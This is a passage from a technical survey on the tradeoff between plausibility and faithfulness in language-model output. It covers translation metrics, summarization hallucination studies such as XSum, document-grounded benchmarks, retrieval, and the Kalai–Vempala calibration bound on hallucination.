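for each source text, and averaged both scores over the test set. Raising the weight *β* from 0.0001 to 10,000 traced out a curve from the most accurate selections to the most probable ones. For the sentence "I've wanted to fly since I was a child", for example, they show one fully accurate translation and another that is less accurate but more fluent by Gemma2's measure.

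The curve falls and bends as Theorem 3.1 predicts, and every system in the competition lies below it. But the shape follows from the method, because maximizing a weighted sum of two scores always traces a falling, concave curve unless one selection is best on both. Flamich and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as verification of the theory. The experiment does show that the candidates with the best accuracy scores were not also the most probable ones, and roughly how much one score falls as the other rises.

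Flamich and colleagues warn that the curve is optimistic, because their procedure picks the best candidate for each test item before averaging. This requires the reference translation, which a real system doesn't have. Suppose human translators render a sentence in two ways, equally often, and the score is 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise. A real system has to choose one version without the reference, so it averages 0.5. A procedure that uses the reference to choose always scores 1 if both versions are among its candidates. They don't discuss an error in the opposite direction. The candidates all come from one model, and a better translator might write something that none of the 1,024 matches, so the estimate is not a strict upper limit on what translation systems can do.

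Log-perplexity is a rough substitute for a divergence. Flamich and colleagues compared each system's average with the average for 20,000 entries of German news text from 2024. The news average was lower than that of every system they examined, so they could treat lower values as more natural. But two very different sets of text can have the same average. A system that answered every request with the same German sentence of typical log-perplexity would get a perfect score, although any judge would notice the repetition. Because a perfect score doesn't require the two distributions to match, the argument that a conflict must exist doesn't apply to this measure.

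Flamich and colleagues suggest correcting log-perplexity for its bias toward unvaried text, using either the system's own probabilities or the length of its output after compression by a program such as Zip. Their curves include neither correction.

### Ratings by human annotators

Human annotators also marked errors in the WMT24 translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Flamich and colleagues sorted these into accuracy and fluency errors and plotted each system's average penalties. Fluency in these ratings is closer to a reader's approval than to realism.

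Higher accuracy went with lower fluency only among the best systems, most visibly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. This pattern results partly from defining the best systems as those that no other system beats on both scores, because the more accurate of any two such systems must be the less fluent. Every competition has such a group unless one entry wins on both scores, so its existence doesn't show that a better system is impossible.

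The entry from the company Unbabel fits the theory more specifically. Its developers had optimized it for Comet, and it led the automatic rankings, but human judges preferred other systems. The annotators rated it high for accuracy and lower for fluency, as one would expect if the developers had improved its accuracy at the expense of naturalness.

Optimizing for a metric can also inflate that metric without improving accuracy. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) examines this problem, which it calls metric interference, in Tower-v2, the model family behind Unbabel's entry. Using Comet to choose among Tower's candidate translations distorted the relation between Comet and other metrics that correlate with it. Human evaluators ranked GPT-4 first for the language pair in one of the comparisons. The organizers of the 2025 competition also warned, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine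 Translation Systems* (2025), that automatic scores may favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidates, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. Unbabel's lead on Comet and lower place with human judges could therefore have arisen without any tradeoff. The annotators' separate marks for accuracy and fluency are better evidence of a tradeoff, but they cover only one system.

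### Opposite correlations in the same data

Differences in sentence difficulty can produce the reversal that Lim and colleagues found between single sentences and whole collections. Suppose an easy sentence has two translations with accuracy and fluency scores of (24, 25) and (25, 24), and a hard sentence has two with (18, 19) and (19, 18). For each sentence, the more accurate translation is less fluent. But over all four translations, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is about 0.95, because both translations of the easy sentence beat both translations of the hard one on both scores.

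Lim and colleagues' largest collection has 11,219 source texts, mostly single sentences, with about ten different machine translations of each. They also studied student translations of 1,079 texts. For these, the human ratings again correlated negatively within most individual texts, but the correlation across the collection was close to zero (−0.09). When the researchers replaced the ratings with probabilities from a translation model, the correlations across three collections were between 0.63 and 0.69, but those within most texts were still negative.

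They argue that the comparison within a sentence is the relevant one for a translator, who has to choose among versions of the same text. This is sensible, but the negative correlations are weak evidence of a limit. Annotators gave full marks for fluency to 55.6% of the machine translations and full marks for accuracy to 58.4%. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the translations had full marks for both. Among the students' translations, the same calculation gives at least 34%. In the example about refunding a book, none of the eight translations had full marks for both, but one scored 25 out of 25 for accuracy and 24 for fluency, losing a point for one minor error.

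The informal argument from probabilities doesn't explain the human ratings well either. If it did, the texts for which the model's probabilities conflict most would also tend to be those for which the ratings conflict most. Lim and colleagues found practically no relation between the two (correlations of 0.003 and 0.022). Their simulation had also suggested stronger tradeoffs for improbable source texts. The translation model's probabilities showed this pattern slightly, but the human ratings did not.

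None of these correlations directly tests Flamich and colleagues' theorem, because they define naturalness only for a system's whole output. They accept that many individual translations are both perfectly accurate and fluent. A system could produce only such translations and still be unnatural in their sense, for example by using one stock phrase far more often than native writers do.

### What happens to single scores

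Several of the same researchers then studied the metrics used to rank translations. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), Shayegh, Peter and colleagues compared pairs of systems using human ratings from five WMT data sets. In 26% to 33% of the pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. A metric that gives each system a single score has to rank either the more accurate or the more fluent system higher in each of these pairs. This limit on single scores is certain, but it doesn't apply to the translations themselves. In the other pairs, at least two-thirds of the total, one system was both more accurate and more fluent.

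The table gives the share of the disputed pairs in which each score agreed with accuracy or with fluency, averaged over the five data sets.

| Score | Sides with accuracy | Sides with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Overall human score | 86% | 14% |
| CometKiwi 22 XXL (a Comet version that needs no reference translation) | 78% | 22% |
| BLEU (word overlap with a reference) | 71% | 29% |
| Comet 22 | 67% | 33% |
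| MetricX-24 (a neural metric from Google) | 64% | 36% |
| Log-perplexity under Gemma 3 | 38% | 62% |

The last row is another reason for caution about the estimated curve. Gemma 3 is newer and larger than the model Flamich and colleagues used, but its log-perplexity agreed with human fluency ratings in only 62% of the disputed pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The overall human score depends more on accuracy than fluency because it adds up the two kinds of penalty, and systems differed more in accuracy (average variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12). This affects which metrics rate well, since researchers judge a metric by its agreement with the overall human score. Shayegh and colleagues recombined the real systems' translations sentence by sentence to build artificial systems that varied more evenly in accuracy and fluency. On the original data, CometKiwi 22 XXL ordered 88.9% of pairs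 correctly, against 86.2% for their version of MetricX. On the balanced data, MetricX led, 83.3% to 80.5%.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that such recombined systems don't resemble real ones. They keep the real systems and weight them differently, so that an evaluator can choose the balance. They measure this balance by dividing the variance of accuracy by the sum of the two variances. In the English–German figures that Shayegh and colleagues report, accuracy's share by this measure was 84% in 2023 and 69% in 2024. Accuracy can therefore seem more or less important from one year to the next because different systems entered the competition. Both papers treat the tradeoff in translation as already proved, and neither tests the proof's premises.

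In *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off in Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) extend the theory to another text task. They define a function that relates a summary's length, fidelity and naturalness, and show that it sets the limit for any summarizer. Like Flamich and colleagues, they let the standard of naturalness differ from the distribution of the source texts. But such a function can also be flat, so defining it doesn't establish that a natural summary must be less faithful to its document.

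## Summaries and answers based on a supplied document

In summarization, plausibility again means realism, while faithfulness means support by the document. A program that summarizes a report has the whole report, unlike one that restores a blurred photograph. It also has no single hidden original to recover, since a report usually has many good summaries. Whether plausibility and faithfulness conflict in summarization is therefore still an open question.

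### Why faithful summaries can also be realistic

Let *S*(*x*) be the set of texts that a document *x* fully supports. A summary is faithful if it belongs to *S*(*x*), however much it differs from any particular human summary. "The plant closed in May after a fire" and "A fire led to the plant's closure in May" can both belong to *S*(*x*).

Suppose people have summarized a large collection of documents, and all their summaries are faithful. Now suppose a system samples each document's summary from the distribution of summaries people would write for it. The system is perfectly realistic, because its summaries as a whole have the same distribution as the human ones. It is also perfectly faithful, because it produces only summaries that a person might have written for that document. So it is impossible to prove that realism and faithfulness always conflict in summarization.

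This system does the same thing as posterior sampling, which doubles the squared error in image restoration. Random choice is harmful there because only one of the possible images is right, but it doesn't reduce faithfulness here because all the possible texts are right. In terms of Blau and Michaeli's theorems, many systems tie for the highest faithfulness, including the human-like one. Some others are unrealistic, such as a program that always copies the document's first sentence.

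The two goals also remain compatible when the mix of documents changes, because the human summaries and the system's summaries change together and both scores stay perfect. In the archive with equal numbers of 1s and 7s, by contrast, a small change in the proportions brought the conflict back.

Under these conditions, a strict form of realism even limits how often summaries can be unfaithful. Suppose the best possible judge, who sees each summary next to its document, can tell the system's summaries from human ones only 55% of the time. The total variation distance between the distributions of system and human summaries for a given document is then 0.10 on average. If people never write unfaithful summaries of these documents, at most 10% of the system's summaries can be unfaithful.

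The argument shows that a perfect system could exist, but not how to build one. A real model only approximates human behavior and will make mistakes. A better model would make fewer of them, whereas no program can avoid the errors caused by a smudged form or a blurred photograph.

### A test for a forced conflict

The argument depends on human summaries being faithful to their source documents. Without that premise, a simple calculation can determine whether plausibility and faithfulness conflict.

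Let *P* be the distribution of documents and *R* the reference distribution of summaries. Let *B* be any class of texts, such as summaries that mention a date, and let *N*(*B*) be the set of documents for which at least one text in *B* is faithful. A perfectly realistic system must produce texts in *B* with frequency *R*(*B*). These texts can be faithful only when the document is in *N*(*B*), so the fraction of all outputs that are unfaithful must be at least *R*(*B*) − *P*(*N*(*B*)).

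Suppose 12% of human summaries add background information, but only 5% of the documents support such additions. Then at least 7% of a perfectly realistic system's summaries must be unfaithful, however capable the system is.

The largest gap of this kind is also attainable, so the condition is exact:

lowest unfaithful share with perfect realism = max over *B* of [*R*(*B*) − *P*(*N*(*B*))].

This follows easily from Strassen's theorem (1965), which gives the conditions under which two distributions can be paired so that most pairs satisfy a given relation. Here, the relation is that the document supports the text.

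If there are finitely many documents and texts, the proof can use a network of pipes. Water enters at each document *x* at a rate of up to *P*(*x*), flows through pipes of unlimited capacity only to texts that the document supports, and leaves each text *y* at a rate of up to *R*(*y*). The total flow is the share of outputs that are faithful, and the outlet limits keep the overall mix of texts correct. The system pairs any remaining documents and texts with each other, and those outputs are unfaithful.

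By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity that must be closed to stop it. Suppose only the outlets for texts in some class *B* stay open. Stopping the flow then requires closing every other outlet, with total capacity 1 − *R*(*B*), and the inlet of every document that supports a text in *B*, with total capacity *P*(*N*(*B*)). The largest faithful share is therefore the smallest value of 1 − *R*(*B*) + *P*(*N*(*B*)) over all classes *B*. Subtracting it from 1 gives the formula.

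The maximum has to cover broad classes as well as narrow ones. Suppose half of the added background in the example is historical and half is financial, and the same 5% of documents support both kinds. Each kind appears in 6% of summaries, so its gap is only one percentage point. Together they appear in 12%, which gives the full gap of seven points.

A system can reduce the conflict by giving up a little realism. If every document has at least one faithful summary, the system can replace its unfaithful outputs with faithful ones, and each percentage point of outputs replaced adds at most 0.01 to the total variation distance from *R*. If the added background is the only source of conflict in the example, a system that left out the unsupported 7% would be completely faithful. The best possible judge, shown one summary, would then correctly tell whether it came from the system or from *R* 53.5%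 of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a conflict that certainly exists can still be too small for most users to notice.

If each document permits only one correct output, the formula reduces to the total variation distance between the reference distribution and the distribution of correct outputs. This is the *coupling inequality*, by which two random quantities must differ at least as often as the total variation distance between their distributions. Suppose the correct answer to a set of yes-or-no questions about documents is "yes" half the time, but 60% of the reference answers are "yes". A program that also answers "yes" 60% of the time must get at least 10% of its answers wrong.

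The choice of reference distribution therefore matters a great deal. In translation, Flamich and colleagues require a standard of naturalness that is independent of the source texts, so the sources may not support natural texts in the proportions the standard requires. They accept that a standard that depends on the data might suit some other applications. Summarization seems to be one, since the natural mix of summaries for a set of medical reports depends on what is in the reports.

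When *R* consists of human summaries of the same documents, a system can be perfectly realistic by matching summaries to documents as people did. Perfect realism therefore can't force a higher share of unfaithful summaries than people produce. The forced share may be lower if a system can match the same summaries to documents that support them better. But if the judge also sees the document, the system has to reproduce what people do with each document, so its unfaithful share is exactly theirs.

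### Human summaries that add facts

In at least one widely used dataset, a very high share of the human-written summaries contain content that the article doesn't support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for the article, separated from the rest of the text. For 500 of the articles, three annotators checked each human summary and four machine summaries. In 76.9% of the human summaries, all three marked at least one word as unsupported.

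Most of this content was additional information, which Maynez and colleagues call *extrinsic* hallucination and found in 73.1% of the human summaries. For example, the human summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London gave the year of the election, 2016, which the article did not mention. Only 7.4% contained *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misstate information from the article or combine it in ways the article doesn't support. Even some of these may be harmless. If an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist would still write "President Obama".

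A system that summarized each article as the journalists did would therefore be unfaithful 76.9% of the time. If the system only had to match the overall mix of summaries, the minimum share of unfaithful summaries could be smaller, because a summary that its own article doesn't support might be supported by another. Calculating that minimum would require checking every summary against every article. There are probably few such matches when the articles report different events.

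This conflict comes from how the dataset was built. It would disappear if the standard were instead a set of faithful summaries that journalists had written from the article alone.

Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true. Between 73.1% and 79.3% of machine summaries had unsupported content, close to the human share. But more than 90% of the hallucinations from the best model, BERTS2S, were false. The model produced faithful summaries for 26.9% of the articles and unfaithful but true ones for another 7.8%.

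Part of the reason is that the argument for no conflict applies to faithfulness but not to factuality. A summary's faithfulness depends only on the summary and the document, but whether an added fact is correct depends on something the journalist knew and the document omits. Suppose an article would fit an election in 2012 or 2016 equally well, and journalists always add the right year. A system that perfectly copied the distribution of human summaries given the article would name each year half the time and be wrong half the time. The article lacks the information needed to choose the year, just as a blurred photograph lacks detail. The system could avoid the error only by omitting the year or learning it from another source.

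Some of the models' errors did not come from imitating the references. Between 16.9% and 19.9% of the models' summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations, more than twice the human rate. One model called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, although the article described him as Goldsmith's likely rival.

Maynez and colleagues also used a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another to choose among the four machine summaries of each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from the best model's 26.9% to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the human summary, fell from 38.4 to 35.9. A drop would be expected because the human summaries contain unsupported facts. But three of the four models had much lower ROUGE scores to begin with, so any method that sometimes chose their summaries would probably have lowered the average.

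### Does rewording make summaries less faithful?

A summary made of sentences copied from the document is almost always faithful, although a sentence can mislead out of context. People usually reword what they summarize, so a system must also reword to produce realistic summaries. Many researchers have thought that this is where plausibility and faithfulness conflict.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the amount of rewording while keeping the model fixed. They used BART, a language model from 2019, and trained versions of it on different sets of news summaries. When the model chose its words, they multiplied the probability of a summary by a penalty for each passage it copied. For a passage of *n* words the penalty was

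2^(−*n*²/*h*²),

where *h* is a setting. With *h* = 2, copying two words in a row halves the probability, and copying four in a row divides it by 16. Two separate two-word passages divide it only by four, so the penalty mainly discourages long copied passages.

Dreyer and colleagues measured how much each summary reworded its source articles, from 0% for a fully copied summary to 100%. Annotators then judged whether a randomly chosen sentence from each summary was consistent with those articles. Dreyer and colleagues call this consistency factuality, but it is faithfulness in the sense used here.

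When the model was trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 91.2% of its sentences were faithful without a penalty, and its rewording score was 17.6%. The strongest penalty raised rewording to 70.8% and lowered faithfulness to 76.7%. The human summaries in this collection score 59.6% for rewording. If we interpolate between the measured settings, about 81% of the model's sentences would be faithful at that level of rewording, about ten percentage points fewer than without a penalty.

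The penalty made that model less faithful, but this doesn't show that every model must become less faithful as it rewords more. The penalty forces a model to use words it would otherwise consider less likely, and a weak model may then make mistakes even though a faithful rewording exists. Faithfulness also differed between versions of the same model that reworded equally, so the amount of rewording alone doesn't determine it. At a rewording score of 50%, the version trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles was faithful 84.4% of the time, and the version trained on XSum only 56.7%.

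Another comparison shows the effect of unsupported references more directly. Dreyer and colleagues trained two versions of BART on Multi-News, a dataset of article groups summarized by professional editors. Both versions learned from the same summaries, but one saw the first 800 words of each group and the other only the first 500, which left out more of the facts in the summaries. At the same level of rewording, the 800-word version was faithful 68.9% of the time and the 500-word version 64.4%. They conclude that the 500-word version learned to hallucinate more.

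Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, asked whether methods reported to improve faithfulness had merely increased copying. They sorted news headlines, each paired with an article's first sentence, into four groups by the share of headline words that came from the article, then trained a separate BART model on each group. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and its headlines were rated faithful 72% of the time. For the model that copied most, the figures were 87% and 89%. A line through the four models' results shows how much faithfulness a model can gain just by copying more.

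Two methods other researchers designed to improve faithfulness raised it from 83.3% for an ordinary BART model to 86.3% and 87.2%. But they also copied more, and they did not consistently do better than models that simply copied the same amount.

Ladhak and colleagues then used human ratings to pick the least copied faithful headline from the four for each article. These headlines were faithful 98% of the time and took 64% of their words from the source. The ordinary model's headlines took 76% of their words from the source and were faithful less often. The 98% is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the headlines and to score them. Even so, for nearly every article, at least one of the four headlines from an old model was both faithful and reworded.

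An automatic selector recovered a small part of this gain. The summaries it chose were faithful 84.2% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model's, and copied much less, with 65% of their words coming from the source. Choosing well is difficult partly because people also find these errors hard to see. In *FEQA (2020)*, annotators agreed less often on whether a summary was faithful when it was heavily reworded than when it was nearly copied.

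Rewording is also only loosely related to plausibility. Dreyer and colleagues asked annotators to compare summaries for coherence and informativeness. The annotators preferred the more reworded version for CNN and Daily Mail articles but the unconstrained one for XSum, and the results for Multi-News were mixed.

### More recent models

By 2025, developers were testing models on much longer documents and more varied requests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google tests, including one for faithfulness to a supplied document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and come from fields such as finance, law and medicine. Users ask for summaries, answers or rewritten text, and the prompts include an instruction to use only the document. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

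The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2% of the time. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average over the whole set of tests but scored 69.0% here. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee faithfulness to a document.

These pass rates understate how much of the responses' content is supported, because one unsupported claim fails a whole response. If each response makes ten claims and each claim has an independent 97% chance of being supported, only about 74% of responses pass.

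The models that judge the responses also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had accepted about 79%. The judges agreed with the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that accepted every response would have agreed more often but found no errors, and Cheng and colleagues chose the judges for their performance on both acceptable and unacceptable responses. The reported figures imply that the two judges would have given this set an average score of about 70%, compared with 79% from people. If they are equally strict with the leading models, the leaderboard understates how faithful those models are.

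Other automatic judges are too lenient. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards (2025)* presents FaithJudge, which shows a model human-annotated examples of hallucinations before it judges a summary. The best version's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, was 84%. It tended to report too few hallucinations, and often accepted summaries with *benign* additions, which the document doesn't support but readers accept because they follow from common knowledge. Like the journalists' additions in XSum, these are unfaithful in the strict sense, so a model's hallucination rate depends partly on how strictly faithfulness is defined.

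Test designers also keep changing the tests, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable. The top score on the first version of Google DeepMind's document test was 83.6% when the test was introduced (Google DeepMind, 2024). The newer version uses the same prompts with different judges and judging instructions, so the lower top score in 2025 doesn't mean models became less faithful. The company Vectara has also replaced its summarization test with a harder one for newer models.

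None of these tests measures realism, so they can't show where a tradeoff lies. They do show that models make unsupported claims even when they have been given the document and a faithful response is available. Some of the patterns also point to ordinary weaknesses in the models. According to research cited in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization (2026)*, language models may summarize the beginning and end of a long document more faithfully than the middle. Missing information would not explain this, since the model receives the middle too.

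Faithfulness does trade off against how much a response says. A model asked to summarize a detailed report's account of wind power might write, "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too." The report supports every word, but the response is of little use. To guard against such responses, the judges used by Cheng and colleagues also fail any response that doesn't properly address the request. The document supports a detailed answer just as well, so a vague one is safer only because a model that writes more has more chances to make a mistake.

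### A method that claims to break the tradeoff

*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) studies conversations in which a model has to use a supplied passage. It defines *expressiveness* as combining engagement with the conversation, natural use of the passage and varied language. Expressiveness in this sense is closer to a reader's approval than to realism.

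In one of their examples, a user mentions the basketball player Stephen Curry and asks whether the model knew that he has a brother. The supplied passage describes Seth Curry's record with one team and his move to another. A faithful but poor reply repeats the passage almost word for word. A better reply answers the question, adds a friendly remark and mentions one of the teams. Both can be completely faithful, because a remark like "That's cool!" contains no claim that the passage could contradict.

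Models often fail to produce the better reply because of how they choose each token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token, which tends to produce copied text. *Top-k sampling* draws at random from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, which makes replies more varied but adds mistakes.

The new method, CoDe, has the model score possible next tokens twice, with and without the passage, and then averages the two sets of scores. The scores computed with the passage get more weight when the model is more confident in them or when the two sets differ greatly. A final step favors tokens closely related to the passage. The method is meant to take facts from the passage and natural phrasing from the model's general knowledge of language.

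With the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, CoDe scored higher than greedy decoding on both faithfulness and variety. One automatic judge rated 90.8% of CoDe's replies as faithful, compared with 86.9% for greedy decoding, and the variety score rose from 31.4 to 35.6. Human annotators comparing the two for naturalness preferred CoDe one and a half times as often as they preferred greedy decoding.

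But on the measure that rewards using the passage without copying it, CoDe scored 29.9, practically the same as greedy decoding and well below top-k sampling's 34.5. Top-k sampling was also slightly more varied, although only 75.3% of its replies were faithful. CoDe is therefore a better compromise than greedy decoding, but it doesn't achieve both the highest faithfulness and the highest expressiveness.

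The results for different model sizes are more informative about whether a limit exists. The table compares greedy decoding with top-k sampling for three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on the same conversations.

| Model size (parameters) | Faithful replies: greedy | Faithful replies: top-k | Score for using the passage without copying: greedy | The same score: top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 90.5% | 85.4% | 37.6 | 45.9 |
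| 7 billion | 91.2% | 88.7% | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| 14 billion | 91.9% | 91.6% | 39.3 | 43.8 |

Random sampling reduced copying in both the smallest and the largest model. It made an additional five in every hundred replies unfaithful in the smallest model, but almost none in the largest. Yang and colleagues also note that smaller models are more sensitive to the choice of decoding method. These results cover only one family of models and one automatic judge, but they are what one would expect if the conflict came from limited skill rather than missing information.

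### What retrieval changes

Many systems now find the document themselves. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection or the web and gives the model the results along with the user's question. The model can then answer from the supplied text instead of from memory, and its answer can be both natural and supported by that text.

Web search can substantially reduce hallucination. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two further questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with web search.

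The remaining errors can arise because the search misses the right page or because the model misreports a page it found. Widely used products still make unsupported claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, in which the sources did not support one claim in nine. Such a claim can still be true, but a reader can't confirm it by following the citation.

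Retrieval doesn't remove the conflict if the search results don't contain the answer. Suppose they lack it for 20% of questions, and the system's designers want its answers to resemble a reference set in which only 5% of responses are that the answer is unavailable. Let *B* be the class of definite answers, which make up the other 95% of the reference set. The search results can support a definite answer to only 80% of questions, so by the test above, at least 15% of a perfectly realistic system's answers must be unsupported. If the reference set instead came from people who had seen the same search results and had admitted when the answer was missing, this minimum would be zero.

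Ambiguity can have the same effect. If a user asks who the mayor of Springfield is, the system might retrieve accurate pages about several towns with that name. It can be faithful by asking which town the user means or by giving the mayor of each. If it has to name one person, it has the same problem as the shop whose customer has two open orders, and reading the pages better won't help.

Sources can also contradict each other. If one page gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1932, a system can faithfully report both dates and their sources. An answer that gives only one date conflicts with one of the pages. The bridge's official records might supply the information needed to settle the date.

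Tests of search often exclude questions on which sources disagree. For the FACTS search test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers three people agreed were correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of these questions correctly, the best result of the 15 models. That score measures how well a model finds and combines information, such as adding up the birth years of three boxers, but not how it handles conflicting sources.

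A retrieved page may also be wrong, like the text that gave the wrong year for Google's founding. An answer faithful to such a page repeats the error, so the system has to depart from the page to answer correctly. Without other evidence, it can't determine whether the page is right.

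## Answering from memory: calibration and facts seen once

When a model answers from memory, faithfulness means factuality, and plausibility means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, such a model must make false statements at a rate that depends largely on that text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must misstate a document it is given, because a program can compare each draft with the document and discard unsupported drafts, a check that isn't available when the model answers from memory.

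### Why error-free text leads to false statements

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and it can do this well yet still generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala imagine a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because it is a likely next word. But if a model writes new posts of this kind by choosing likely words, nearly all of them will be false, because the vast majority of plausible combinations of person, meal, restaurant and day never happened.

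Kalai and Vempala call such facts *arbitrary*, meaning that no rule lets anyone work out the ones missing from the training text. Even if every sentence there is true, the model learns only how often people post about lunch and what the posts look like. If it produces new posts as often as the real source does, most of them will be false.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to whole statements rather than single words, because early models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word and still wrote mostly gibberish.

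Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a text from the real source makes the statement *y*, and let *g*(*y*) be the probability that the model makes it. Put all statements to which the model gives the same probability into one group *B*. The model is calibrated if, for every statement *y* in every group,

*g*(*y*) = *p*(*B*) / |*B*|,

where *p*(*B*) is the group's total probability in the real source and |*B*| is the number of statements in it. The model's probability must therefore equal the average real probability in the group. *Miscalibration* is the total variation distance between *g* and this averaged version of *p*. (In the theorem, Kalai and Vempala group statements with similar probabilities, not just identical ones.)

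Suppose the training text never mentions Ana's birthday, and the model completes "Ana's birthday is" by giving each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. In real text, the right date has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so the average over the 365 dates is also 1/365. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on this question, even though its answer is wrong 364 times out of 365.

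Calibration is a much weaker requirement than realism. An exact copy of the real distribution is calibrated, but so is a model that gives every possible statement the same probability.

Standard pretraining tends to produce calibration because miscalibration leaves an easy improvement available. Suppose 80% of real texts fall in some set *T*, but only 70% of the model's outputs do. Raising all the probabilities in *T* slightly and lowering the rest would make the model a better predictor. Kalai and colleagues make this exact. If *s* is the factor that multiplies the probabilities in *T* before they are rescaled to add up to 1, the training loss (the average negative log-probability of real text) changes by

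−*p*(*T*) log *s* + log(1 + (*s* − 1) *g*(*T*)).

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is *g*(*T*) − *p*(*T*), so the loss is at a minimum only if the two shares are equal. Any model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should end up with a small gap.

### Missing mass and the Kalai–Vempala bound

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement from the real source doesn't appear in the training text. Nobody can observe it directly, but the *Good–Turing estimate* approximates it by the share of training statements that appear exactly once, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate.

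This works because a statement removed at random from the training text is absent from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The expected share of statements that appear once therefore equals the expected missing mass for a training text one statement shorter. If half of the posts about lunch appear only once, about half of future lunch posts will describe a lunch that isn't in the training text.

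The theorem assumes that the training statements are all true, that they come independently from an unchanging source, and that each text contains at most one. It also needs two assumptions about the statements themselves:

- *Sparsity*: plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- *Regularity*: given the training text, all the statements missing from it are equally likely to be true, and have the same expected probability of appearing in future text.

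Then, for any training method, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *F* is the number of facts, *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods and *n* is the number of training texts. Suppose the monofact rate is 50%, miscalibration is 2%, there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and the model learned from a million texts. At least 47% of the model's statements of this kind must then be false.

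The proof has two steps. First, a calibrated model must give unseen statements almost as much total probability as the real source does, because its probabilities are averages of the real ones over groups of statements. A group may mix seen and unseen statements, but under the two assumptions this makes little difference. Second, almost all unseen statements are false and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

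No general lower bound on the hallucination rate could be much higher than this one. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorizes the training statements and usually repeats them, but outputs a randomly chosen unseen statement at a rate equal to the monofact rate. The program is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

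In their 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result from the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from real text, which they assume to be error-free, and half are random picks from the set *E* of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier by labeling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise.

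Let err_iiv be the share of wrong labels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of errors in the text the model generates. Their theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here, *V* is the set of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's outputs above the threshold and the share of real texts above it.

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a real text. Each error it accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates that error with probability greater than 1/|*E*|. The share of accepted errors is therefore at least twice as large in the model's output as in the test.

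The classifier rejects real texts below the threshold. If they make up a share *b* of all real text, they add *b*/2 to the classifier's error rate. At least *b* − δ of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Valid statements make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, because there are |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, is errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

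The argument applies to any model that assigns probabilities to text, whether or not it generates one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for models that respond to prompts, in which "I don't know" can count as a valid response.

### Birthdays, capitals and grammar

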